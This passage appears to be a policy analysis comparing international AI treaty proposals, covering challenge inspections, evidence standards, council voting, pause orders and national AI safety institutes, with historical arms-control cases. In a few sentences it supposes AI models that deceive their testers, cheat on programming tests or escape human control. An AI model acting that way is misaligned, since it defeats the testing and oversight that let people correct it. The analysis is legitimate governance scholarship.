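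Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent last-minute disputes. But the article doesn't prevent a state from withdrawing its approval after it learns a team is coming. The article is also written as if a state always requests the inspection, so it is unclear who besides the inspected state must approve the team when the agency's own analysis prompted the inspection.

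No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, though the council can change the number. The limit protects states from harassment, but a violator's allies could use up the quota by requesting inspections of harmless sites. The council would have to approve each request, so this would work only if the council were careless or sympathetic.

### Who can block an inspection

Under the book treaty, an inspection needs a majority of eight votes on the 15-member council. An accused state with a seat can vote but has no veto. The coalition agreement requires consensus, so either the United States or China can block an inspection of itself or of a friendly state.

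MIRI partly makes up for this by having the United States and China run their own verification programs, with full access to the technical body's information. That is probably realistic, since neither government would rely on an international agency for something so important. The arrangement also means that smaller members could be inspected whenever the two countries agreed, while neither of the two could be inspected without its own consent.

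MIRI models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, but the convention's rule on approval is almost the reverse of MIRI's. Under Article IX, each member has the right to an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, without delay. The Director-General checks that the request is in order, chooses the team and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the team arrives. The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

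The convention's council has 41 members, and 31 of them must vote against an inspection to stop it. If most members abstain, the inspection goes ahead, whereas under the MIRI drafts it would not. The book treaty is closer to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not in force and requires 30 of 51 council members to vote for an inspection.

The accused state also has less control over the team under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It can refuse an observer from the accusing state, but the inspectors record the refusal in their report. The council later considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs. The MIRI drafts have no comparable penalty for a baseless request, but their inspections would be faster. The convention's verification annex gives the accused state up to 36 hours after the team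 reaches the country just to bring it to the site's perimeter.

As of July 2025, no state had used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection procedure, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention. Members have preferred specially arranged missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. They have also used a milder procedure in which the OPCW's council asks the accused state for an explanation. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows France following up in May on a joint request for an explanation made in March.

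The risks to the accuser explain the lack of requests. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, and even a successful request may reveal how the accuser knew where to look. The accused may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. The same concerns would apply to AI, although a government that seriously feared extinction might care less about embarrassment.

MIRI's drafts improve on the convention in one respect, because the agency's own analysis can start the process. The chemical weapons secretariat can't begin an investigation by itself, as the OPCW (2025) told its members in October. But states can also neglect the preparations for a procedure that is never used. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. A 24-hour deadline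 would be of little use if inspectors were still waiting for visas.

The coalition agreement might work better if its inspections were modeled on the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year without a vote. Those inspections covered only sites listed under the treaty, so the United States and China would also have to accept inspections of undeclared sites, perhaps starting with two or three a year.

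### How much proof is enough

The MIRI drafts use different wording for each decision. A challenge inspection requires "credible information". Sanctions and other responses under Article XI require the Executive Council to "determine" that a violation occurred, but the drafts don't specify how sure its members must be. One government might vote for a finding because a violation seemed more likely than not, while another might insist on near certainty. (The voting rules for these findings differ between the two drafts.)

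A state needs only "credible evidence" to take Protective Actions, and it can judge that evidence itself, so attacking a suspected data center could be easier than inspecting it. If seven of the fifteen council members voted for an inspection, it would fail by one vote. Any of the seven could still decide that the evidence was credible and attack the site, provided it could argue that force was necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

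MIRI's reason for the low standard is that if ASI could kill everyone, waiting for certainty might mean waiting too long. But the International Court of Justice has demanded much stronger evidence from states that claim self-defence. In 2003 it ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, which the United States had justified partly by blaming Iran for a mine that damaged a warship. The court called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the self-defence claim. A state that acted on merely credible evidence might therefore satisfy Article XII of the AI treaty and still lose in court.

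A better rule would require stronger evidence for more severe responses. Credible information could be enough for an inspection, since a mistaken inspection does little harm. Sanctions could require evidence that a violation is more likely than not. Force could require clear and convincing evidence, unless waiting for it would probably let the developer finish training. That exception would need narrow wording, because every state that wanted to attack would claim it.

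### Secret intelligence and the lesson of Iraq

The best evidence of a hidden training run may come from an intercepted call or a spy inside the project. A government that showed this evidence to the council would be showing it to other governments, including rivals and possibly the accused. The book treaty requires the agency to share enough information for every member to judge an alleged violation in a declared run. It has no such rule for undeclared sites, where the evidence is most likely to be secret.

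Iraq shows the risk of relying on intelligence that other states can't check. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. The main source was an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence would not let American officers question. The Council's members couldn't question him either. He later admitted that he had made up the story.

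Washington did give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger, and by early March 2003 the agency's experts had established that they were forgeries. UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March anyway. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

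More intrusive inspections alone would not have prevented the Iraq war, since inspectors were already there and wanted more time. An AI treaty could usefully allow secret intelligence to trigger an inspection but require any finding of violation to rest on evidence the agency's staff had checked. This rule would have excluded Curveball's story, but it would also leave some real violations unpunished because nobody could confirm them safely.

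Iraq also struggled to prove that it no longer had banned weapons, partly because it had destroyed many of them in secret and kept poor records. The MIRI drafts' rule on certifying chip destruction should prevent a similar dispute.

An agency that won't act on foreign intelligence can miss violations. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a secret weapons program. They might have looked elsewhere if the agency had been willing to use foreign intelligence. In 1993, the agency did use it in North Korea. Its governing board examined American satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites and demanded access to the sites. Sharing the photographs revealed something about what American satellites could see, but it let the board examine the evidence for itself.

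### When a state refuses inspectors

Suppose satellite images and a technician's report suggest that a state is hiding 2,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse. The book treaty's council votes nine to six to approve an inspection. The state keeps the inspectors out and claims the building contains secret missile parts.

A state that refuses access has broken Article X, which requires access within 24 hours. The council can determine that this is a violation and use any of its responses short of force. Force is harder to justify, because Article XII, paragraph 2, permits Protective Actions against ASI-related activities that violate Article I or Articles IV to VIII. Article X is not on that list, so a refusal alone is not enough. Article XI makes this less clear, because it lets the council recommend Protective Actions after any violation. But it can do so only "under Article XII", so that article's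 conditions presumably still apply.

The result would be different at a declared data center, because Articles V and VII separately require access to declared sites and both are on the list. A state therefore has more legal protection when it refuses access to a secret warehouse than when it refuses access to a facility it has honestly declared. The drafters probably did not intend this. Article V also requires "timely access to relevant facilities" while the agency oversees the initial collection of chips into declared sites, which might cover the warehouse in the treaty's first months, but probably not later.

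An accuser would have to argue that the refusal is evidence of another violation, such as hiding a cluster. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 gives this argument some support. After British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the area, but it required the inferences to leave no room for reasonable doubt. The images, the technician's report and the refusal might together be credible evidence of an undeclared cluster. The accuser would still need to link the chips to ASI, since the presumption of intent doesn't cover hidden hardware.

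There is a case for leaving Article X off the list. The warehouse might really contain missile parts, and a treaty that allowed strikes after any refusal would give aggressive states an easy pretext. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state protect unrelated secrets and propose alternatives to full access. The MIRI drafts require inspectors to protect sensitive information but provide no such alternatives. For chips, a simple alternative might be to measure the building's power use. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, so a building using much less than that could not be running a covered cluster at full power. Inspectors could check this without seeing a missile, although they would miss chips that were switched off.

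North Korea's case suggests how to treat a state that refuses every alternative. In 1993, North Korea rejected the IAEA's demand for an inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board still found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The board didn't have to prove that North Korea had diverted plutonium, because the agreement allowed a report whenever the agency could not verify that no diversion had occurred. An AI treaty could similarly presume that a state has an undeclared cluster if it rejects both inspectors and a workable alternative. That presumption would last until the state let inspectors in, and it would justify sanctions without proof of what the site contained. Negotiators could still require separate evidence before anyone used force.

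This presumption would do little to constrain the two founding members of the coalition agreement. If China suspected a violation at a warehouse in Nevada, the United States could block an inspection by withholding its consent in the council. It would then have no duty to open the building and would not have broken Article X.

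## Which body declares a violation

Under both MIRI drafts, any member can accuse another of a violation, but only the Executive Council can confirm one, and it must do so before it can use the responses in Article XI. Confirmation also helps governments that have no spy satellites of their own. If the United States accuses China and China denies it, Indonesian officials need more than either country's word before they join in sanctions.

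The two drafts describe this power in nearly identical language but give it to very different councils.

### A council of fifteen

In the draft on If Anyone Builds It, five of the council's fifteen seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Conference of the Parties, in which every member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms and spreads the seats across the world's regions. Each council member has one vote and none has a veto.

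The council needs a quorum of two-thirds, or ten members, to decide anything, and a finding of violation needs a majority. The draft leaves unclear whether that means a majority of all fifteen members, which is eight votes, or only of those who vote. Under the second reading, six votes are enough if only ten members attend and all vote. International bodies usually don't count an abstention as a vote, so if four of those ten abstained, four votes could find a state in violation.

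Article III supports the lower number in one place, where it describes a vote by members "present and voting" after 24 hours without consensus. But that sentence is about accepting or rejecting "changes", so the drafters may have had technical rules in mind. Their commentary, however, models the voting on the IAEA's statute, under which a majority of those present and voting decides most questions. Six is therefore the more likely reading. Article X requires a majority "of the Executive Council", or eight votes, for a challenge inspection, so the council might, oddly, need more votes to search a warehouse than to declare its owner in breach.

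In June 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in non-compliance with the votes of fewer than half its members. The case concerned a suspected secret reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007. Seventeen of the 35 members voted in favour, six voted against, eleven abstained and one was absent. The finding was valid, but Russia and China had opposed it and the Security Council never acted on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a higher bar, requiring two-thirds of all its council's members, or 28 of 41, to approve any decision of substance.

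An accused state could also use the quorum to block a finding. The council can't decide anything if six of its fifteen members stay away, so an accused permanent member would need only five allies. Under the six-vote reading, those allies would help it more by staying away than by voting against the finding. Negotiators could fix both problems by requiring eight votes whatever the attendance and letting a second meeting go ahead without a quorum.

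Under a majority vote, neither the United States nor China could block a finding against itself, and a decision backed by countries from several regions would be harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. But elected members are open to pressure. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while that country sat on the UN Security Council. A great power accused of secretly training a frontier model would have far more at stake than in most Security Council votes.

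A state might ignore a finding that it violated the treaty. In December 1939 the League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union, a permanent member of its council, for attacking Finland. Seven of the council's fifteen members voted for expulsion. The Soviet army kept fighting until Finland ceded territory the following March.

If Anyone Builds It concedes that governments may not trust an agency to stay independent of its strongest members, or may find it politically impossible to give one so much authority. Under its draft treaty, eight countries' votes would be enough for the council to order the United States to surrender chips, even if none of the eight had a frontier AI company. It is hard to imagine the US Senate approving that today. If Anyone Builds It presents the treaty as an illustration of what would work if leaders around the world had already recognised the danger.

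The stated reason for the five permanent seats is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have struggled without the five nuclear powers as central partners. This overstates their importance, since China and France joined only in 1992, 22 years after the treaty entered into force. An AI treaty could probably also start without France or Russia. It could not do much without the United States and China, and the coalition agreement is based on that fact.

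### Two members and two vetoes

The coalition agreement requires the United States and China, the first members of its council, to agree on all "proactive" decisions, but it doesn't define "proactive". If the word covers anything the council actively decides, including a finding of violation, neither country can be found in violation without its own vote. The word may instead cover only new policies, since the same clause refers to "proposed changes". A finding would then be a reaction to events, and the draft would contain no voting rule for it.

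The difference hardly matters while the council has two members, because a majority then requires both. It would matter if the council grew, as the drafters expect it may. On a five-member council, the narrow reading might let four members find the fifth in violation, while the broad reading would let any member, including the accused, block the finding. MIRI's summary describes the council as governing by "unanimous consensus", which favours the broad reading. It also suggests that the council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. The council could be neutral in a dispute between other countries, such as Brazil and India, but not in one between its own two members.

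Other member states have little influence. The council may invite some of them to join its debates, but they cannot vote. The council can delegate powers to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's staff of experts, but the United States and China can each veto that body's decisions. The other members cannot change the rules either, because amendments take effect when the council agrees on them.

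Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting the existing distribution of power. They argue that no AI agreement is viable without both the United States and China, and that a small council can adapt the rules quickly as the technology changes. Outvoting one of the two might also drive it out of the agreement, leaving a country with thousands of AI researchers under no restrictions. Later proposals also give the two countries a special role. A plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July recommends a deal among all the major powers, and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China in particular.

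The consensus rule works well for approving training runs but badly for declaring violations. Inspectors from both countries must approve any declared run above 10²² FLOP, so either country can stop a run it objects to. American inspectors could, for example, refuse a Chinese request to train a model just under the cap. But the council also needs consensus to declare a violation, so if China trained that model in secret and the Americans found out, China could block the finding.

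World trade law had the same defect until 1995, because a country that lost a trade dispute could block the adoption of the ruling against it. The World Trade Organization reversed the rule, and a ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. An AI treaty could likewise let the technical body report a violation and make the report final unless the United States and China both rejected it. Neither country could then block a report against itself, though they could still jointly reject an obvious mistake. Both would have to trust the technical body much more than the present draft assumes.

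### Can each power verify for itself?

The drafters address the deadlock by having the United States and China each run an independent verification program, which would make a joint finding less important. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow also left verification to each side.

Those treaties show how the method works when one side thinks the other has cheated. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space. No court or council ruled on the dispute, but the US government kept raising it and held up further arms agreements, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation. The Soviet Union then dismantled the radar.

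In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a cruise missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and Russia denied it. The two could argue in the treaty's joint commission, but the commission couldn't settle the question. NATO's members jointly endorsed the American finding only in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty the following August.

A government can therefore learn through independent verification that its rival is cheating, and the pressure that follows is sometimes enough to make the rival stop. But both disputes lasted at least five years, and a developer could train many models in that time. An AI model might also escape human control during such a dispute, a risk that missile sites and radars did not pose.

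Even if the United States knew of a violation, without a joint finding it couldn't have the council order Chinese chips into custody or call for sanctions by all members. It could still impose its own sanctions, leave the agreement, or take Protective Actions, which don't require a finding. Blocking the council therefore leaves the accuser to act alone or do nothing, which is a serious flaw in an agreement meant to minimise the use of force.

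Smaller members would be worse off, since the technical body would have to give its full data only to the United States and China. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* would instead give an international organization and every participating nation significant capabilities to monitor and halt dangerous AI development anywhere. No single government could then shield a project by withholding its vote, but many more governments could stop a harmless one by mistake or out of rivalry.

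A more modest remedy would let the technical body publish its factual conclusions even when the council can't agree on a finding. The chemical weapons convention's members did something similar for Syria. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW into who had used chemical weapons there. The next year, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization's secretariat identify those responsible, and its investigators later attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force. A similar rule in the coalition agreement would need an exception to the two vetoes, or the accused could block the report.

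### Leaving it to the Security Council

The Miotti-Wasil treaty has no council of its own and sends reports of suspected projects to the UN Security Council. The Security Council can use its coercive powers only when a situation threatens international peace, whether or not a state has broken a treaty. A training run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP could break the treaty without posing such a threat. A resolution also needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

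Experience with biological weapons is discouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no enforcement agency and lets its members complain to the Security Council. No member did so until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running a military biological program in Ukraine. Russia asked the Council for a commission of inquiry and got two votes, its own and China's. Three members voted against and ten abstained.

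For disputes between members, the Miotti-Wasil treaty refers to Article 33 of the UN Charter, which lists peaceful methods such as negotiation, mediation, arbitration and going to court. The method must be "of the parties' choice", so an accused state can reject arbitration and insist on more talks indefinitely without breaking the rules. The clause closely follows one in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons but leaves out the paragraph that lets a meeting of member states help settle a dispute and recommend a time limit.

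The treaty leaves the members, voting rules and powers of its enforcement agency to later talks. That may be reasonable, since Miotti offers the text as a template. Two countries could bring a compute cap into force without first agreeing on the most contentious institution. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also left the details of inspection to later agreements, but it could rely on the IAEA, which had existed since 1957, and AI has no equivalent.

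### The campaign proposals

PauseAI proposes an agency with the power to approve training runs. This simplifies part of deciding whether a violation occurred, because an inspector can check whether a run had approval without judging whether the model is dangerous. Someone still has to settle the facts if the developer denies that the run took place or claims that it was too small to need approval. The 2024 and 2025 versions of the proposal include no procedure for settling such disputes and no voting rule, though negotiators might copy the 35-member board of the IAEA, on which the agency is modeled.

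PauseAI's 2025 version rules out vetoes while the treaty is being written, so it would be strange to let one country veto the findings made under it. The 2026 version lets a coalition of countries veto deployments and the values and instructions that developers give a system, but it doesn't specify how many countries that takes. Unlike a veto over findings, this veto errs on the side of caution and doesn't help a state that has broken the rules. The power of American and Chinese inspectors to refuse a training run is similar.

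*A Narrow Path* would separate politics from judging, with an international commission to run the system and a tribunal to settle disputes. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), has a similar division, with a political council, an agency and a separate mechanism for adjudicating disputes. Judges with fixed terms would be harder to lobby than diplomats who take orders from their governments, but they would probably be slower, and governments would still have to agree on whom to appoint.

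Someone must be able to declare that TAISC's own Joint AI Safety Laboratory has broken the rules. The governments that paid for the laboratory and hoped to share its results would have a conflict of interest, so the decision ought to belong to a body with no part in it. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty*, which also proposes a joint laboratory, calls for a separate commission to monitor compliance but doesn't give any body the power to declare a violation.

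| Deciding body | Members | Votes for a finding | Can the accused block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council, MIRI book treaty | 15 | 8, or a majority of those voting | No |
| Executive Council, MIRI coalition agreement | 2 at first | Both | Yes, if it is the United States or China |
| UN Security Council, which receives reports under the Miotti-Wasil treaty | 15 | 9 and no veto | Yes, if it is a permanent member |
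| IAEA board, for comparison | 35 | A majority of those voting | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention council, for comparison | 41 | 28 | No |

### The same run in China and in Brazil

Suppose China secretly trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a military data center. The United States learns of it from chip sales records and an engineer who has fled abroad, and shares convincing evidence with the other members.

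Under the book treaty, the United States would seek eight votes to be safe. With Britain and France on its side, it would need five of the ten elected members. China would vote against, Russia might too, and both would pressure the other members. If China and Russia persuaded four elected members to stay away with them, the council would have no quorum. If the vote went ahead and passed, China would officially be in breach and every member would have a good reason to join in sanctions, but China might still keep the model and the chips.

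Under the coalition agreement, China would withhold its consent, so there would be no finding. The United States would have all the technical body's data and could act alone, and the presumption of intent would help it justify force. The other members would have to choose whom to believe. Under the Miotti-Wasil treaty, the United States could report the run to the Security Council, where China has a veto, and the two governments would then have to consult each other.

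If Brazil trained the model instead, the book treaty's procedure would be the same. But Brazil would have less money and influence to use on the council's members, so they would be much more likely to find a violation. Under the coalition agreement, the United States and China could declare Brazil in violation as soon as they agreed, and no other country, including Brazil, would have a vote. Brazil would probably complain, with some justification, that the two countries with the most advanced AI had exempted themselves from a law they imposed on everyone else.

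Brazil would be more likely to avoid a finding if it were allied with one of the two council members, since either could block it. A company that wanted to evade the cap could look for a country with such protection. The UN Security Council has the same weakness. It voted unanimously for sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, but in May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions over the country's missile launches.

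The coalition agreement's procedure for findings is therefore most reliable against countries that are years behind in AI, and useless against the two closest to ASI. A majority vote would be better, even if a great power might defy it. If China rejected a finding, other countries would still know what had happened and could restrict sales of chips or equipment in response. The best argument against majority voting is that China and the United States might never join a treaty that uses it, in which case the treaty couldn't produce a finding against either.

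### Recusal and appeal

Neither MIRI draft prevents a state from voting on its own case. In a council of fifteen, a recusal rule would be easy to add and would matter only in a close vote. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs civil aviation, lets its council decide disputes between states but bars members from voting on disputes to which they are a party.

A council of two has no such simple solution. If the accused stood aside, the accuser would decide the case alone, and if both stood aside, nobody would be left to decide it. The United States and China would therefore need outsiders. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which two hostile governments set up in 1981, has nine members. Each government appoints three, and the other three come from other countries. The United States and China could ask a similar panel to answer narrow factual questions, such as whether a training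 run had exceeded the cap, and choose the response themselves.

Neither draft gives a state the right to appeal a finding it thinks is wrong. If Anyone Builds It allows an appeal only against excessive delay in the agency's review of a proposed training run. Its Conference of the Parties does "consider compliance matters" that the council reports, but the draft doesn't specify whether the Conference could overturn a finding. A state found in violation would certainly argue that it could. The Conference might be a fair place for an appeal, since all members have a vote there, if the treaty set a deadline and a voting rule.

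The International Court of Justice has no role in either draft. It appears only in the drafters' commentary, which describes how the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages members to take disputes there. The court can hear a case only if both states have consented, either in advance or once a dispute arises. Among the Security Council's permanent members, only Britain has accepted the court's jurisdiction in general, with exceptions. A clause in the AI treaty could supply the consent, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have avoided such clauses before. Both joined the Genocide Convention but opted out of its article on the court.

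A judgment might not settle much. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The agency could instead ask the court for an advisory opinion, if the UN General Assembly authorised it. The opinion wouldn't be binding, but it could help settle what an ambiguous phrase like "not permit" means before anyone is accused.

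Under the Chicago Convention, states can appeal the aviation council's decisions to the International Court of Justice. In May 2025 the council held Russia responsible for the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Russia appealed in September. An appeal suspends most council decisions. That rule would be dangerous in an AI treaty, because a developer could finish its training run before the court ruled. The run should stay stopped until the appeal ends. If the state wins, it will have lost some time but can restart the run.

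Negotiators would also have to make sure the appeal body couldn't be disabled. Since 2019 the World Trade Organization has had no working appeals court, because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. A country that loses a trade dispute can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, unless the two sides have made other arrangements.

### Pausing a run without a finding

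Under Article IV of the book treaty, the agency can stop a training run even if nobody has broken a rule. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can pause a single run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses a similar idea but leaves the judgment to national safety institutes.

A pause order is less accusatory than a finding of violation, so a government can obey it without admitting guilt. It also lets technical staff react to what they see in a model without waiting for diplomats to vote. The draft gives the power to order a pause to "the ISIA", the agency as a whole, and doesn't specify whether the staff can use it alone. They probably can, since the drafters want the technical side to make rapid decisions under the council's oversight.

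The power applies only to runs that the agency is monitoring, which means those a state has declared, so it can't be used against a secret run until somebody finds it. It also depends on a vague word. A model that cheats on a programming test might worry one official but not another, and the draft gives the developer no appeal. Requiring written reasons and a review of the pause every 30 days would reduce the risk of an arbitrary order without weakening the power in an emergency.

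In the coalition agreement, the technical body has the same power, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. If the body paused an American run because the model had begun to deceive its testers, the United States could veto the order. The Chinese inspectors at the site could have refused permission before the run began, but the draft gives them no separate power to stop it once it has started. Exempting pause orders from the veto for 30 days would solve this. The agreement already lets emergency changes to the FLOP limits stand for 30 days before they need the council's approval.

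Even then, much would depend on the Director-General's independence. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the first Director-General of the OPCW, and the organization's members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he didn't get his job back. The book treaty requires a two-thirds vote of the council to recall a Director-General. Under the coalition agreement, the United States and China would have to agree on the appointment and on any second four-year term. A Director-General who hoped to be reappointed would think carefully before pausing a training run in either country.

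## Findings of unacceptable risk by AI safety institutes

The MIRI drafts set a fixed cap on training and add the power to pause a worrying run. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on pauses alone, so companies could train larger and larger models until an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, judged one too dangerous.

The Existential Risk Observatory has published two versions of this proposal, which differ in how much training would have to stop. In an essay for Time in late 2024, it proposed that signatories halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to escaping human control. The institutes would decide when that point had been reached, and one decision could stop a whole industry. In the March 2025 paper by Scholefield and colleagues, the institutes would judge one model at a time. If an institute found one company's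 model unacceptable, a rival with a nearly identical model could keep training until an institute had examined that one too. The paper also adds other malfunctions and malicious use, such as help with biological weapons, to loss of control as grounds for a pause.

Scholefield and colleagues have not revised the paper since. When the paper came out, the Existential Risk Observatory mentioned a possible framework convention on other risks, such as mass unemployment. Otto Barten, one of the paper's three authors, presented the treaty again that May in the podcast *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025).

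### How an audit would lead to a pause

Developers above the institutes' compute threshold would have to accept audits during training, at intervals the institutes approve. Public testers would get deeper access than ordinary users have, sometimes including the model's weights. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. An institute could also demand a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk stays below a set level.

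The essay in Time suggests a risk level of 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000, for loss of control, which it describes as the standard for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite a looser American goal for reactors, a chance of core damage below 0.01% a year. Neither figure transfers easily to AI, because a damaged reactor core is a regional disaster at worst, whereas the Observatory is worried about extinction. The risks also add up across models, so ten models that each carried a 0.002% annual risk would together have about a 1% chance of causing a loss of control within fifty years.

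A more serious problem is that the proposal is inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", which puts the burden on the developer. But their next sentence requires a pause only if the institutes "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk", which shifts the burden to the institutes. If an institute's results were alarming but inconclusive, the first sentence suggests that training should stop, while the second would let it continue.

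### When a danger becomes a breach

A risk finding doesn't accuse anyone of a violation, so developers and governments have less reason to hide a bad test result than they would under a fixed cap. A state is in breach once its government ignores a finding and lets training continue, but the paper names no body to declare the breach and sets no deadline for the pause or penalty for refusing it. Scholefield and colleagues think it "may be beneficial" for an international institution to carry out inspections, since that would reduce suspicion between states, but they don't give the institution the power to rule on what it finds.

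The abstract goes further and describes an international network of institutes "with authority to pause development". Such a network could order a company to stop, and everyone could see whether the company's government backed the order. However, the detailed recommendations, which are probably the better guide to the intended design, leave the pause to states.

The paper also doesn't define a pause, so a company could stop training a dangerous model and still use it internally, for example to write code for the next one. The paper doesn't specify when training may resume either, though presumably the institute would first have to reverse its finding.

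### When two institutes disagree

The paper requires a pause if "AISIs" (AI safety institutes) find unacceptable risk, but it doesn't specify which institutes or how many. It therefore leaves open whether an American company would have to pause training if the British institute concluded that its new model might evade human control but the American institute judged it safe.

If one institute's finding were enough to stop a model, a Chinese institute could stop every American model, and vice versa. If only the institute in the developer's own country counted, each government would in effect judge its own companies. Requiring all the institutes to agree would let that home institute block any finding, much as the United States and China can in the coalition agreement's council.

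Scholefield and colleagues lean towards relying on the home institute. They expect that institutes will need to recognise one another's results, because each may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. In this example, the American institute might have examined the weights while the British institute saw only the model's answers. The American government could reasonably reply that its testers knew more, although the British institute could still be right.

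The British institute might not get to test the model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. An American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and that these were "American companies". The British regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Britain and the US are close allies, so a Chinese institute could expect much less access.

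One solution would be a short automatic hold. If any institute gave written reasons for thinking a model unsafe, the developer would stop while testers from both institutes and a third country examined it with full access. Each institute could call only a few holds a year, so that rivals couldn't use them to delay each other repeatedly. The British and American institutes set a precedent for joint testing in 2024, when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together.

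### When a government refuses to act

Suppose the American institute agrees that the model is unsafe, but the president won't order a pause because a Chinese company is only a few months behind. The United States would be in breach on any fair reading, but there would be no body to declare it, so each of the other parties would have to decide for itself. China would probably decide quickly and might treat the breach as a reason to stop pausing its own models.

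A government in this position may find it easier to prevent a finding than to defy one. The Observatory's essay in Time cites as an advantage that the institutes are public and therefore independent of the mostly private AI companies. But the institutes aren't independent of the governments that fund them, and those governments may want their companies to win. A minister could narrow the tests, delay the report or replace the director. Without a finding of unacceptable risk, the duty to pause would never arise.

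Negotiators could make this harder by requiring institutes to send their results to every party at the same time as to their own government, and by protecting institute directors from dismissal. Military projects would still be difficult to check. Scholefield and colleagues want the treaty to cover them, but if a defence ministry developed a model, one part of a government would be auditing another, and foreign testers would be unlikely to get access.

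### What the institutes can do now

Britain's institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. It tests models before and after release but can't compel a company to hand one over. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs said that the institute "is not a regulator". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in Britain's rules. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced it (Rough, *AI safety*, 2026). A British law would have limited reach because most leading developers are American or Chinese.

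The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A year later, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the key decisions to the National Security Agency instead. The agency's director sets a classified standard for the hacking abilities of AI models and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government then asks participating developers for access to a model that meets the standard up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. By then, the training that a conditional treaty is meant to interrupt may be over.

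The order does not let officials require permission for a model, though two law firms describe the relevant clause slightly differently. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* describes it as disclaiming any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, while K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls it an explicit prohibition on them. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Later that month, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary too.

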